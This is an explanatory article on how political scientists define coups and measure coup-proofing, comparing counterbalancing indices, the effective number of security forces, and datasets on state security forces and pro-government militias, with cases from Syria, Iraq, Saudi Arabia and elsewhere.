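# Measuring coup-proofing and counterbalancing of security forces across countries

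## How rulers protect themselves from their own armed forces

A ruler needs soldiers to defend the state and keep him in office, but those soldiers have the weapons to remove him. Coup-proofing is any measure a ruler takes to make a coup less likely to be tried or to succeed. He may raise a second army to watch the first, give sensitive commands to relatives, dismiss officers he distrusts, pay the rest well, or keep soldiers out of the ministries that control armed men. Governments other than dictatorships also worry about standing armies. *Coups and Conflict* (Powell 2012) begins with the early United States, where the government cut the Continental Army to 700 men within six months of the end of the Revolutionary War. It soon cut the force again, to eighty privates and a few officers guarding stores at Fort Pitt and West Point, although European powers still held territory on the country's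 borders.

Rulers have reason to fear coups. Archigos, a dataset of political leaders, lists more than 500 who lost office by irregular means. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, found that coups removed more of them than all other irregular causes together, and over five times as many as rebellions, the next most common cause. To learn across many countries whether coup-proofing lowers that danger, and with what drawbacks, political scientists must first measure how much of it each ruler has done.

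### What counts as a coup

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt effort by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting chief executive. Because the target must be the chief executive, the definition excludes a revolt by Nepalese police over bad food rations, which is a mutiny, and the pressure that forced out the Argentine president's cabinet in 1959 but left him in office. The perpetrators must come from inside the state, but they may be civilians, as in Senegal in 1962, when the prime minister tried to take power and failed to win over the army. Foreigners may play only a supporting role. The 1953 overthrow of Mosaddeq therefore counts as a coup, because Iranians carried it out with American help, but the Tanzanian army's expulsion of Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979 does not.

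The illegality rule excludes ordinary political pressure, such as a Thai general's public advice to the prime minister to resign in 2008. A coup need not involve bloodshed. Self-coups, in which a ruler seizes extra powers, also fall outside the definition because they do not unseat the ruler. "Overt" means that somebody visibly moved to take power. Plots and rumours do not qualify, partly because the press often misses them and governments invent them to justify repression.

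Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days, though they concede that a week is somewhat arbitrary. By this rule, the plotters who displaced Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. The alternative, asking whether the plotters installed the government they wanted, would require coders to know what they wanted, which is hard to establish because plotters nearly always claim to want democracy.

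Powell and Thyne merged fourteen earlier lists into 2,141 candidate events and checked the doubtful ones against news archives. They rejected 171 because they could find no evidence of them, 167 because nobody had openly tried to take power, and 153 because the fighting was a rebellion. Their final list, which includes a handful of recent cases they added, has 457 coup attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. The *New York Times* supplied 77 per cent of the sources they list, so failed attempts in places with few Western reporters may be missing. To test for this, they compared the share of unverifiable events across regions. They found no statistically significant difference, though the share was highest where Western coverage was thinnest.

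The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* also counts conspiracies, which Powell and Thyne would leave out. These make up 281 of the 1,161 events it lists from 1945 to early 2026. The difference is especially important for studying coup-proofing, because if a ruler's informers break up a plot before anyone acts, the Cline Center may record an event that Powell and Thyne do not.

### The main kinds of coup-proofing

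Much of the vocabulary comes from James Quinlivan, a RAND Corporation analyst who wanted to explain why Saddam Hussein had survived defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. In *Coup-Proofing*, Quinlivan (1999) compared Iraq with Syria and Saudi Arabia. He counted fifteen successful coups in Syria between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad carried out the last and was still president when Quinlivan wrote. Quinlivan found five practices common to the three regimes: reliance on family, ethnic and religious loyalties, an armed force parallel to the regular army, several security agencies that watch the army and each other, technical training for regular officers, and the money to pay for these measures.

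The parallel army is central to what later writers call counterbalancing, the form of coup-proofing that sets other armed forces against the regular military. Such a force is a counterweight if it is outside the regular military's chain of command and close enough to the seat of power to resist a coup. Quinlivan argues that it must be large, loyal and near enough to fight any disloyal units that reach the regime's critical points, and that it needs comparable weapons for regular officers to take it seriously. It need not be able to win a civil war. The Saudi National Guard, for example, recruits from tribes that stood by the kingdom's founder, Ibn Saud, in a 1929 revolt. Its larger garrisons lie between the capital and the regular army, which the government has stationed on the periphery.

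Rulers can also recruit for loyalty in the regular army. Scholars use the term ethnic stacking when a ruler fills the officer corps or key units with members of his own ethnic group. Syria is the standard case. By 1970, officers from the Alawite religious minority held nearly all the principal positions of power. The size of the ruler's group limits this method. Alawites made up about 12 per cent of the population, and Quinlivan calculated that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 joined the security forces, there would be 13.7 for every 1,000 Syrians. Policing a population in open conflict can take 20 per 1,000. A ruler from a small group therefore has to keep the posts that matter most in a coup for his own group and admit other groups to the rest.

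Purges remove the officers a ruler distrusts. After the Baath Party took power in Iraq in 1968, it dismissed suspect officers and commissioned party members to replace them. Rulers use pay and privileges to keep the remaining officers loyal. The Saudi state passes subsidies to loyal tribes through the National Guard, while Syria, which had less money, let security officials profit from smuggling across the Lebanese border. Rulers also put civilians in charge of key ministries, which affects who can give orders to armed men in a crisis. Jin (2024), in *Coup-proofing*, cites Gabon, where forces that normally answer to the interior minister helped to defeat Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang's coup attempt in 2019. A military officer running that ministry might have sided with the plotters.

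Scholars disagree about whether all of these measures should be called coup-proofing. Powell's dissertation divides them into those that reduce the military's willingness to attempt a coup and those that reduce its ability. Pay mainly affects willingness, and counterbalancing mainly affects ability. Jin excludes pay and political favours from his definition, arguing that a richer and better-connected army is better placed to carry out a coup. This objection has merit, and it means that one researcher may treat a rise in military spending as coup-proofing while another treats it as the opposite.

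### From plot to consolidation

Edward Luttwak, whose 1969 handbook on coups shaped Quinlivan's thinking, described a coup as the infiltration of a small but critical part of the state, which the plotters then use to cut the government off from the rest. Soldiers lead most coups, and Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026) found in *Coup leaders* that high-ranking officers are the largest group of leaders. A few plotters first talk among themselves, then recruit commanders whose troops can reach the ruler, the broadcasting station and the main barracks. On the chosen day those troops move, and the plotters announce that the government has fallen.

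At that point, most of the armed forces will have joined neither side. Their commanders watch to see who is winning, because backing the loser may end their careers or their lives. Benin's failed coup of December 2025 was decided at this stage. According to Modern Ghana's *Benin's failed coup*, about a dozen plotters captured the national television station and broadcast from it, occupied a military camp and took the two most senior army officers hostage. Nigeria then sent fighter jets, and the West African regional bloc Ecowas sent troops, after which the waiting units concluded that the loyalists would win. If they had expected the plotters to win, the plotters could have moved on to consolidation, in which officials, soldiers and the public accept the new rulers and the seven-day period ends.

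A counterweight can interfere at two points along this path. Before the coup, it makes coordination harder, and Albrecht and Eibl (2018) describe counterbalancing as a strategy meant to do this. Quinlivan explains that a trained officer who expects to meet a parallel army will want several times its combat power, so he must recruit more units. Each new unit means more conversations, and any of them may be reported to the security services. If every officer approached had an independent one-in-twenty chance of reporting the plot, ten approaches would expose it about 40 per cent of the time and thirty approaches almost 80 per cent. Quinlivan also counts the training of regular officers as coup-proofing, because skilled officers see the military risks more clearly and depend more on detailed plans that somebody can discover.

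Once a coup has started, members of a counterweight force can have their own reasons to fight it. Jin, following the political scientist Erica De Bruin, notes that forces outside the military's command develop interests separate from the army's. A guard that owes its pay and weapons to one ruler cannot count on keeping them under the next. Fear can also motivate resistance. Quinlivan observes that Iraq's secret police had committed too many crimes on the regime's behalf to be able to change sides, and that when Kurdish rebels took a prison defended by 300 secret policemen and guards, none of the defenders survived. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, concluded from cross-national data and sixteen case studies that resistance matters more than obstacles to coordination.

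If counterweights mainly make it harder for plotters to coordinate, countries that have them should see fewer coup attempts, whereas if they mainly resist coups, officers may keep trying but fail more often. A researcher who records only successful coups cannot tell these two mechanisms apart.

Counterweights can also block one another. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, his brother Rifaat commanded the Defence Companies, a parallel force of four brigades that was the largest in Damascus. In February 1984 the president's Special Forces and Republican Guard deployed in the capital to counter a possible bid for power by Rifaat, who backed down after more than a month of confrontation. Counterbalancing succeeded here, but the episode also illustrates the guardianship dilemma, the problem that a force strong enough to protect a ruler is strong enough to remove him.

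### Why the arrangements are hard to measure

Rulers conceal much of what researchers want to count. The Iraqi leadership was embarrassed by how heavily it relied on men from Saddam's home town, Tikrit, and in 1976 it banned public figures from using names that showed their tribe, clan or place of origin. The ban removed one of the simplest clues to an officer's background. Quinlivan could give only rough estimates of the size of each loyal group because Saudi, Syrian and Iraqi demographic data were either unreliable or secret.

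A force can also change its purpose but keep its name. Iraq's Republican Guard was a single brigade that protected the regime when the war with Iran began in 1980. By 1986 it had seven brigades, and after a change of strategy in 1987 it grew to twenty-eight, recruited far beyond Tikrit, and became the army's main offensive force. One division appears to have stayed in or near Baghdad during the 1991 ground war. After that war Saddam formed a Special Republican Guard to protect himself from threats that included the ordinary Republican Guard. Coding the Guard as one counterweight throughout will miss these changes in its role, and counting its full strength in 1988 will include brigades that were at the front.

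Cause and effect are even harder to separate because the rulers who most fear a coup may do the most to prevent one. Suppose rulers at high risk face a 10 per cent chance of a coup attempt each year, and all of them raise guards, which cut the chance to 6 per cent. Suppose secure rulers face a 2 per cent chance and raise no guards. Comparing the two groups would make guards appear to triple the risk, when they had actually reduced it. The bias could also run the other way. Jin reports that some studies find more coup-proofing as the risk of a coup rises and others find more as it falls. According to *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025), timing is essential because dividing the armed forces invites retaliation. If rulers wait until their officers are weak, they will raise guards when coups are already unlikely, and a comparison will overstate how much the guards reduce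 the risk.

A long period of calm does not prove that the danger of a coup has passed. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concluded that coup-proofing helps rulers stay in office longer but that the general risk of a coup stays high.

Researchers usually organize observable data by country and year. Each row of the table covers one country in one year, such as Syria in 1984, and the columns record features such as the number of armed forces outside the army, the ruler's ethnic group and military spending. Another column records coup outcomes. Powell and Thyne code a successful coup as 2 and a failed one as 1, and a researcher can enter 0 where nobody attempted one. Jin's table covers 76 countries from 1965 to 2005 and has 2,947 rows, fewer than the 3,116 that complete records would give.

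The format lets a researcher compare Syria with Gabon, or Syria in 1965 with Syria in 1985. But each row covers a whole year, which can hide large changes within it. In February 1984, Rifaat's companies were the strongest force in Damascus, and by June he had left the country on his brother's orders. Consecutive rows for the same country are also often nearly identical, so 2,947 rows contain far less than 2,947 separate pieces of evidence. Coup attempts are rare too. Powell and Thyne's 457 attempts average about seven and a half a year worldwide, so nearly every row in such a table records a year without one.

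## Counting rival ground forces by size

The most direct way to measure counterbalancing is to list a country's armed forces and count the people in each. Other forces can do little to stop an army that holds nearly all the soldiers, but plotters have to reckon with rival forces when several organisations share them. Political scientists have built two main measures on this idea. One is an index that combines the number of forces with the size of the paramilitaries. The other is the effective number of forces, which weights each force by its share of the soldiers.

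### An index of branches and paramilitaries

In *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, Belkin and Schofer (2003) mainly wanted to measure the danger of a coup attempt. They observed that neither France nor Syria had had a successful coup for more than thirty years, although specialists would agree that the danger was much higher in Syria. Syria had the conditions that make coups possible, which France lacked, but Asad kept his officers in check with patronage, ethnic stacking and counterbalancing. A researcher who judges danger only by counting recent coups will give both countries the same score.

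They therefore measured the risk of a coup separately from the precautions against it. Their coup-risk score combines the strength of civil society, the legitimacy of the regime and whether a coup had succeeded in the previous ten years. They measured civil society by memberships in international non-governmental organisations, because no count of domestic associations covered every country. They measured legitimacy by adding two existing ratings of how openly and how stably political groups compete. They converted each part to a z-score (a country's distance from the average in standard deviations), reversed the signs of the first two so that higher values mean more risk, and added them up. Between 1960 and 2000, France had the lowest average score, at -4, and North Yemen the highest, at 4.11. The quarter of country-years with the lowest scores had 7 coups and coup attempts, or one for every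 195 country-years, while the quarter with the highest scores had 198, or one for every seven.

Belkin and Schofer built the counterbalancing index from entirely different components. They counted each country's military and paramilitary organisations, calculated the size of the paramilitaries relative to the total armed forces, converted both figures to z-scores and added them. The index covers 1,908 country-years from 1966 to 1986 and runs from -4.04 to 5.92, with a standard deviation of 1.70.

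A score of zero on this index means average counterbalancing for the sample, not an absence of it, and very different countries can share that score. Suppose the average country has four forces and a paramilitary ratio of 20 per cent, with standard deviations of two forces and 20 percentage points. A country with six forces and no paramilitaries scores 1 - 1 = 0. A country with two forces and a paramilitary ratio of 40 per cent scores -1 + 1 = 0, but only this second country has a large paramilitary force to rival its army. The count of organisations also gives a palace guard of 500 the same weight as an army of 100,000.

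Belkin and Schofer then tested whether governments at higher risk of a coup divide their forces more. Each additional point of coup risk was associated with 0.296 more points of counterbalancing, after they controlled for wealth, military size, regional conflict, domestic unrest and other factors. Between the country-years with the lowest and highest risk in the sample, that is a difference of about two and a half points of counterbalancing, or one and a half standard deviations. When they measured risk only by the number of coups in the previous ten years, countries with more coups had slightly less counterbalancing.

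They suspected that the simpler measure was biased, because a ruler who divides his forces effectively will have no recent coups and will look safe. That is plausible, but their argument assumes that danger leads to counterbalancing, the same claim that the better result appears to confirm. They acknowledged a referee's point that the negative relationship could have other explanations.

### The effective number

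Pilster and Böhmelt built their data to study whether coup-proofing makes armies fight worse, in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (2011), and extended the data in later work. The data cover both the number of rival forces in a country and the strength of each. Pilster and Böhmelt list every military or paramilitary organisation that can fight on the ground and record its personnel, including regulars and active reserves but not standing reserve forces. They then divide each organisation's personnel by the total for all the organisations to get its share.

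They then apply a formula that Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera published in 1979 for counting political parties. As Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster, in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects*, print it, the effective number for one country in one year is

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

where each s is one organisation's share of the ground personnel. The sum in the denominator has a simple meaning. If a researcher picked two soldiers at random from the whole pool, it is the chance that both would come from the same organisation. With one army of 100,000 the chance is 1, so the effective number is 1. With two equal forces the chance is one half, and the effective number is 2. If three forces hold 60, 20 and 20 per cent of the soldiers, the squares are 0.36, 0.04 and 0.04, which sum to 0.44, and the effective number is about 2.3. The largest value that n forces can produce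 is n, when all are the same size.

| Shares of ground personnel | Sum of squared shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 98%, 2% | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 80%, 20% | 0.68 | 1.47 |
| 60%, 40% | 0.52 | 1.92 |
| 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.44 | 2.27 |

Squaring the shares keeps small forces from inflating the number. A guard with 2 per cent of the soldiers raises it only from 1 to 1.04, whereas a plain count would rise from 1 to 2. A value of 2 also describes the same balance in any sample, which is not true of the index. In the data that Böhmelt and colleagues used, the highest value is 4.58, for Russia in 2000, and the value for France in 1994 is 1.69.

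The results still depend on how the person compiling the list divides up the forces. An army with 60 per cent of the soldiers and an interior ministry force with 40 per cent give 1.92. If the compiler lists the ministry's troops as two organisations of 20 per cent each, the number rises to 2.27, although the forces themselves have not changed.

### What the headcount leaves out

The formula ignores location, so the Saudi National Guard would count the same if its garrisons stood on the Yemeni border instead of protecting the capital. It also gives the same weight to a rifleman and a tank crew member, though Quinlivan considered comparable weapons essential. A force made up of machines would add nothing, because the formula counts personnel.

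Command matters as much as position. The effective number counts a gendarmerie under the defence ministry the same as one of equal size under the president, although only a force outside the military's chain of command can serve as a counterweight. Headcounts also do not measure willingness to fight, and a force of 20,000 conscripts with no reason to resist a coup may stay in its barracks.

Because the formula uses shares, the number can change even if the counterweight stays the same size. An army of 100,000 and a guard of 25,000 give 1.47. If the government halves the army after a war, the number rises to 1.8. If a new war doubles the army to 200,000, the number falls to about 1.25. Pilster and Böhmelt found that rulers facing serious foreign threats invest less in coup-proofing, and they explain this as a shift of attention to the foreign enemy. Part of the pattern could be arithmetic,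 since countries at war enlarge their armies. A change in the number is still meaningful, because a guard of 25,000 is a weaker check on 200,000 soldiers than on 50,000. But a researcher cannot infer from it that the ruler has changed his policy towards his own officers.

France shows that a fairly high effective number can have little to do with coups. Belkin and Schofer's data give France the lowest average coup danger in the world, yet its effective number in 1994 was higher than that of a country whose army is four times the size of its only rival. France has a large gendarmerie, a military force that does police work. Böhmelt and colleagues concede in a note that a divided security sector may simply be more differentiated, for reasons unrelated to coups. They treat this as noise that makes their own estimates conservative, but it is a larger problem for someone who wants to know whether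 a particular government is guarding against its army. Former French colonies inherited similar paramilitary units, so part of their score may date from before independence.

### The figures behind both measures

Both measures draw on *The Military Balance*, the annual survey of the world's armed forces published by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS). Belkin and Schofer used the volumes from 1966 to 1986, and Pilster and Böhmelt took their headcounts from the same series. Few other sources cover nearly every country over several decades, so any flaw in *The Military Balance* affects most research on effective numbers.

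Colgan (2011), in *Venezuela and Military Expenditure Data*, used Venezuela under President Hugo Chávez to illustrate limits in the reliability and validity of military data from the IISS and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Both institutes' figures were widely used while observers disagreed about whether Chávez had raised spending dramatically. SIPRI's *Improving South American military expenditure data* attributes the weakness in its own series to off-budget spending, meaning money that reaches the armed forces outside the published defence budget. Colgan's evidence concerns spending, so it gives no estimate of the error in headcounts. Headcounts are still suspect, because a government that pays for a force off the books may also leave its members out of published totals.

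De Bruin (2021) wrote in *Mapping coercive institutions* that a lack of reliable, comparable data on security forces across states and over time had hampered the search for systematic patterns. She built a new dataset to fill this gap.

The effective number is comparable across countries and over time only if forces are listed consistently. If a survey lists the border guards separately in one country but counts them as part of the army in another, the two numbers do not measure the same thing. A change in how one country's forces are listed can be just as misleading. Suppose a country has an army of 100,000 and a militia of 20,000, and the survey's compilers overlook the militia for ten years. When they first list it, the effective number jumps from 1 to about 1.38, and a researcher will date the start of counterbalancing ten years too late.

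In *Do Democracies Engage Less in Coup-Proofing?*, Pilster and Böhmelt (2012) justify their measure mainly by arguing that counterbalancing is likely to be the central element of any coup-proofing effort. They add that dividing the forces affects officers' willingness to intervene and limits their ability to do it, whereas other methods work mainly on willingness. This is a good reason to measure counterbalancing before pay or promotions, but it does not resolve doubts about the accuracy of the headcounts.

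Statistical methods address some of those doubts. Böhmelt and colleagues use country fixed effects, which give each country its own baseline and compare it only with itself in other years. If the survey always understates the size of a country's militia to the same degree, the baseline absorbs much of the error, but it does not absorb an error that begins or ends partway through the period. They also re-ran their analysis with the logarithm of the effective number, which reduces the influence of extreme values such as Russia's, and most of their main results held.

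### Whether rulers copy each other

Böhmelt and colleagues questioned the usual assumption that a ruler divides his forces in response to conditions at home. A wrong decision about the army can get a ruler killed, so he has good reason to study what other rulers do instead of experimenting. He may learn from their results, or simply copy what most of them do, assuming they know better. Either way, the effective number of forces in one country should rise when it rises in countries that the ruler regards as similar.

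They tested two kinds of similarity. In one, all non-democracies are each other's peers, because authoritarian regimes tend to face more danger from coups. In the other, two countries become peers once both have had a coup attempt, and each counts more for the other the closer together their latest attempts were. Argentina had coup attempts in 1975 and 1976, but Suriname had its first in 1980, so the two have no tie before that year. The data cover 145 states from 1976 to 2005, or 3,497 country-years. The model predicts each country's effective number in a given year from its own number the year before, the weighted average of its peers' numbers that same previous year, and controls such as wars, population, income and political instability. Fixed effects for each year remove shocks that hit all countries at once.

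Peers with a shared history of coup attempts had a small positive effect. When their average rose by one point, a country's own number rose by about 0.01 the following year and, because each year's number depends heavily on the last, by about 0.04 in the long run. Böhmelt and colleagues illustrate these figures with a jump in the peer average from France's 1.69 to Russia's 4.58. But that is a gap of 2.9 points, so their coefficients imply a rise of about 0.03 in the short run and 0.11 in the long run.

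A stricter model includes both kinds of peers together and allows that a country's counterbalancing may affect its choice of peers. In this model, the short-run effect of peers with coup experience is larger, at 0.026, but its margin of error runs from roughly 0.002 to 0.05. Even at the central estimate, the long-run effect of the France-to-Russia jump is under 0.3, smaller than the false rise from listing the overlooked militia. An effect of this size could matter across many countries and decades but would be hard to detect in any one of them.

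In that stricter model, the effect of other non-democracies is no longer statistically significant, and Böhmelt and colleagues conclude that rulers learn from shared experience, not shared institutions. Two checks in the online appendix to *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects* weaken this conclusion. Non-democratic peers have a significant effect once the researchers take logarithms, and so do countries with similar scores on a scale from autocracy to democracy, when these replace the simple group of non-democracies. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that peers matter than it does about which peers matter.

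The analysis also does not show that imitation is the cause. Countries whose latest coup attempts were close together in time may also share a region, a foreign patron or a supplier of military training, any of which could push their forces in the same direction. Year fixed effects account for worldwide changes but not for changes confined to one region, such as West Africa. Böhmelt and colleagues point to the Organisation of African Unity as a network through which rulers could learn from each other, but they document no case of a ruler changing his forces after learning of another ruler's methods there.

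The appendix tests the domestic explanation more directly by adding an estimate of each country's own coup risk, which Powell had calculated from income, economic growth and the timing of past coups. Neither this estimate nor the coup risk of a country's peers had a significant effect on the effective number. Böhmelt and colleagues conclude that a country's own coup risk is unlikely to drive its level of counterbalancing, which appears to contradict Belkin and Schofer.

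However, the two studies make different comparisons. Belkin and Schofer's method uses differences between countries as well as changes within them, so Syria's higher danger and more divided forces count as evidence when compared with France. Fixed effects remove such lasting differences and test only whether a country's effective number rises above its usual level in years when its danger does. Conditions such as weak civil society change slowly, and a ruler who created a guard before 1976 and kept it will show no response. Böhmelt and colleagues warn that fixed effects make the influence of slow-moving variables hard to estimate. The studies also use different measures of danger and counterbalancing and cover different years. The null result is good evidence that the effective number does not track short-term changes in danger, but weak evidence that danger plays no part in explaining which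 countries divide their forces.

Even if a peer effect exists, domestic fear may still matter. A ruler who learns that other governments with recent coups are raising guard units may conclude that his own officers are more dangerous than he had thought, and the number of rival forces then rises because of both his neighbours and his own army. Timing can also hide the link with domestic danger, because a ruler who waits until his officers are too weak to retaliate will raise the number after the greatest danger has passed.

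The effective number therefore describes how a country divides its soldiers better than it describes how much its ruler fears them. To learn why the number rose, a researcher has to find out which force grew, when it grew and who commanded it. In Iraq, the wartime growth of the Republican Guard would have raised the number far more than the later creation of the smaller Special Republican Guard, although only the latter was a response to Saddam's fear of his own troops.

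## Recording presidential guards, paramilitary police and militias one by one

National totals do not show whether a president has raised a palace guard or hired more border police. To capture that difference, researchers give every armed organisation its own entry, which records who commands it, who joins it and where it operates. The main datasets of this kind cover state security forces, secret police and pro-government militias (organised armed groups aligned with the government but not part of the regular security forces). Different teams built these datasets for different purposes, so an armed group can appear in one and be missing from another, and its absence from one does not mean that the army had no rival.

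### Forces that belong to the state

The widest list of state forces came out of research on why some failed coups turn into civil wars. De Bruin (2016), in *How Coups Escalate to Civil War*, argued that this happens when several independent forces are deployed near the places that plotters need to capture. To test this, she needed to know where each country kept its forces and who commanded them, but she found that existing data covered too few countries and years and used inconsistent rules about which forces to include.

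De Bruin's State Security Forces dataset has entries for 375 forces in 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. She set out to cover security forces outside the traditional military, including police, interior troops (armed units under an interior ministry), state militias and presidential guards. The dataset also includes some intelligence services. Rulers use different kinds of force to counterbalance the army. Among the cases in her later book, Ghana created a presidential guard in the 1960s and Mali a popular militia, while Sierra Leone and Cuba relied on paramilitary police, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*.

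De Bruin records how the state commands, staffs, equips and deploys each force. The command data distinguish a guard that reports to the president from a police force that reports to the defence minister. Staffing includes recruitment, which matters because a militia of party volunteers may react to a coup differently from a militia of conscripts. Equipment shows whether a force could fight an armoured brigade or only patrol streets, and deployment shows whether it could reach the presidential palace in time.

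She planned to collect this information for each country and year so that researchers could track a force whose role changes, as the role of Iraq's Republican Guard did in the 1980s.

*6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021) reports drawing on more than 2,200 sources for its entries, including government documents, press reports and the memoirs of people who took part in coups. This is an average of about twenty sources per country over fifty-one years. Some of them must cover long periods, but a force can move its garrison or change its commander in a year that no source describes. The entries are probably more accurate for countries that attract historians and journalists.

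### Which forces could resist a coup

De Bruin describes individual forces and also counts the potential counterweights in each country, which are forces outside military command and close to the centres of political power. A general who joins a coup can order his own units to stay in barracks, but not a guard that answers to the president.

The following invented country shows how the two conditions work.

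| Force | Personnel | Who commands it | Where it is based | Counterweight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 100,000 | Defence minister | Throughout the country | No |
| Border gendarmerie | 40,000 | Interior minister | Frontier | No, too far away |
| Capital garrison police | 10,000 | Defence minister | Capital | No, under military command |
| Presidential guard | 2,000 | President | Capital | Yes |

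The country has one counterweight, and the effective number of its forces, which weights them by size, is about 1.97. If the president disbands his guard, the number of counterweights falls to zero, but the effective number falls only to 1.92. Losing the guard may decide the outcome of a coup, yet it barely changes a measure based on troop numbers.

Like Belkin and Schofer's count of organisations, the count gives a small guard the same weight as a large one. It also depends on how near the capital a force must be to qualify. An armoured brigade just outside the limit, with a good road to the capital, could be more dangerous to plotters than a lightly armed police battalion inside it.

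Syria's Defence Companies qualify as a counterweight by command and location in 1983, and also in February 1984, when their commander, Rifaat al-Asad, confronted the president's Special Forces and Republican Guard. All three forces would have added to Syria's total, although the Defence Companies were then the main danger to the president. De Bruin aptly calls such forces "potential" counterweights, because a researcher can tell from command and location which forces could fight a coup, but not whose side their commanders would take.

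### Militias and their links to government

Many armed groups that support a government do not appear on any official list of its forces. Carey, Mitchell and Lowe (2013), in *States, the security sector, and the monopoly of violence*, introduced the Pro-Government Militias Database to cover them. The first version used more than 3,500 sources and identified 332 militias between 1981 and 2007. Carey, Mitchell and Paula (2022), in *The life, death and diversity of pro-government militias*, revised the whole database, extended it to 2014 and raised the total to 504. Because of the revision and the seven added years, the increase does not measure growth in the use of militias.

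The *Pro-Government Militias Database Version 2.1 Codebook* (Carey and Mitchell 2022) sets four conditions for including a group. Sources must identify the group as pro-government or as sponsored by a national or regional government, but sharing an enemy with the government is not enough. Sources must also identify it as separate from the regular security forces. It must be armed, though machetes or clubs are sufficient and it need not have used them. It must also have some organisation, such as a name or a leader, which rules out spontaneous mobs.

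The second condition excludes ordinary police, special army units, and police with military status such as the French gendarmes and Italian carabinieri. The database still includes death squads that members of the security forces secretly organise, because those members are acting outside their formal organisation.

Carey and Mitchell separate informal militias from semi-official ones by whether the state formally acknowledges the link. The Janjaweed, militias that fought for the Sudanese government, are informal even though the government may have armed or trained them. India's Village Defence Committees are semi-official because they have a recognised legal status. A few groups, such as the Gladio networks in Cold War Europe, fit neither description. Governments organised these networks formally, with training inside NATO, but hid them from most parliaments, so the researchers code their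 status as unclear.

Whether a militia is semi-official or informal does not show whether it could check the army. A semi-official militia may be subordinate to the regular security forces and so unable to serve as a counterweight, while an informal one may answer to the president alone. Separate variables record whether a group is linked to a state institution, an individual leader, a governing party, the military or a regional government. Others record whether its purposes include protecting a leader, and whether coup-proofing is one of the benefits it offers the government. A researcher studying coups needs to use these variables to select the relevant groups, because the total number of militias includes village patrols that never come near the capital.

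One entry in the Pro-Government Militias Database, on a group in Haiti, shows how hard that selection can be. The group's members came from the security forces, and its purpose was to protect a leader. Supporters of Jean-Bertrand Aristide, Haiti's president in the 1990s, claimed that it was a presidential security service. If they were right, it resembled an official guard, which would belong in a list of state forces. The group had between 30 and 300 members, and its location is unknown. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the entry whether it was close enough to the presidency to resist a coup, although a group that protected the president would presumably have been near him.

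### How missing reports affect the militia data

One person codes each country, a second checks the work against the evidence, and the principal investigator settles disagreements. This should catch careless coding, but it cannot supply unreported information. The researchers rely mainly on English-language sources and expect the database to undercount militias.

Gaps in the sources also affect the coding of the groups that do appear. If no source indicates that the government created a militia, Carey and Mitchell code it as not created by the government, and they do the same for government weapons, training and shared personnel. This rule is workable for groups that journalists have covered closely but risky for a force that a ruler has built in secret, because the better he hides his role, the more independent the force will look in the data.

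Dates cause a larger problem, because reports often mention a militia for a few years and then stop without recording whether it disbanded. The main change from version 2.0 to 2.1 is that the file with one row per country and year offers two ways to handle this. One method assumes that a militia continues until a source reports its end. The other uses the last year of reported activity as the end date, provided that year is before 2010. If reports of a militia begin in 1985 and stop in 1991, the first method counts it as existing for all thirty years from 1985 to 2014, and the second for only seven. If militias appear to protect rulers under only one of these methods, that result depends more on the assumption about end dates than on what militias do.

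The database also gives each group one fixed set of characteristics. Size, for example, is an estimate of the group at its largest, so a militia that grew from 200 members to 20,000 is listed at 20,000 even in its early years, and researchers have to read the accompanying notes to see the change. The data are therefore much better suited to determining whether a country had militias than to tracking how strong they were.

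A militia's entry in the database can end even if its members and weapons stay the same. When a president loses office, the groups affiliated with him no longer count as pro-government unless they form a link with his successor. A group also normally leaves the database if the police or army begin to act against it. Carey and Mitchell make an exception if the executive still supports the group, for example to prevent a coup. This exception is sensible because a militia that a ruler keeps as protection against his own army is likely to come into conflict with that army.

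### Why a gendarmerie differs from the Janjaweed

*Auxiliary Force Structure* (Böhmelt and Clayton 2016) explains why governments raise paramilitary forces in some circumstances and militias in others. Its example of a paramilitary force is the French National Gendarmerie, which has a direct and public link to the state, formal duties such as counter-terrorism, and training and equipment close to the army's. The Janjaweed, a militia, had only a loose, informal link to Sudan's government, more autonomy, and irregular tasks such as intimidation.

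These differences affect what each can do for a ruler. A paramilitary force takes time and money to build because it needs barracks, salaries and officials to supervise it. A government can mobilise a militia quickly through ethnic, religious or local networks, with little training, but it gives up control over the force. In Iraq, Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki called on militias to help fight Islamic State. They helped to halt its advance, but then used their new power to pursue their own interests and committed widespread human rights abuses.

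Most of the reasons Böhmelt and Clayton give for raising militias concern rebels and civilians. Regular troops train mainly for conventional war and rotate between postings before they can learn who is who in a village. Local patrols in Peru and Guatemala had that knowledge. Recruiting villagers into a militia also keeps them from joining the rebels. In addition, governments can use militias for violence they want to deny. In 2000 a death squad made up mostly of off-duty security agents killed separatists, civilian sympathisers and journalists in the Indonesian region of Aceh, and because its ties to the state were informal, the state was shielded from responsibility.

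None of these tasks requires a force that can defeat the army. A village patrol hundreds of miles from the capital does nothing to protect a ruler from his generals, and a death squad of off-duty soldiers may take orders from those generals. By contrast, the Fedayeen Saddam, which Böhmelt and Clayton class as paramilitary, had 30,000 to 40,000 of the most loyal recruits. It helped to guard Saddam Hussein and used intimidation to strengthen army commanders' resolve and prevent desertion.

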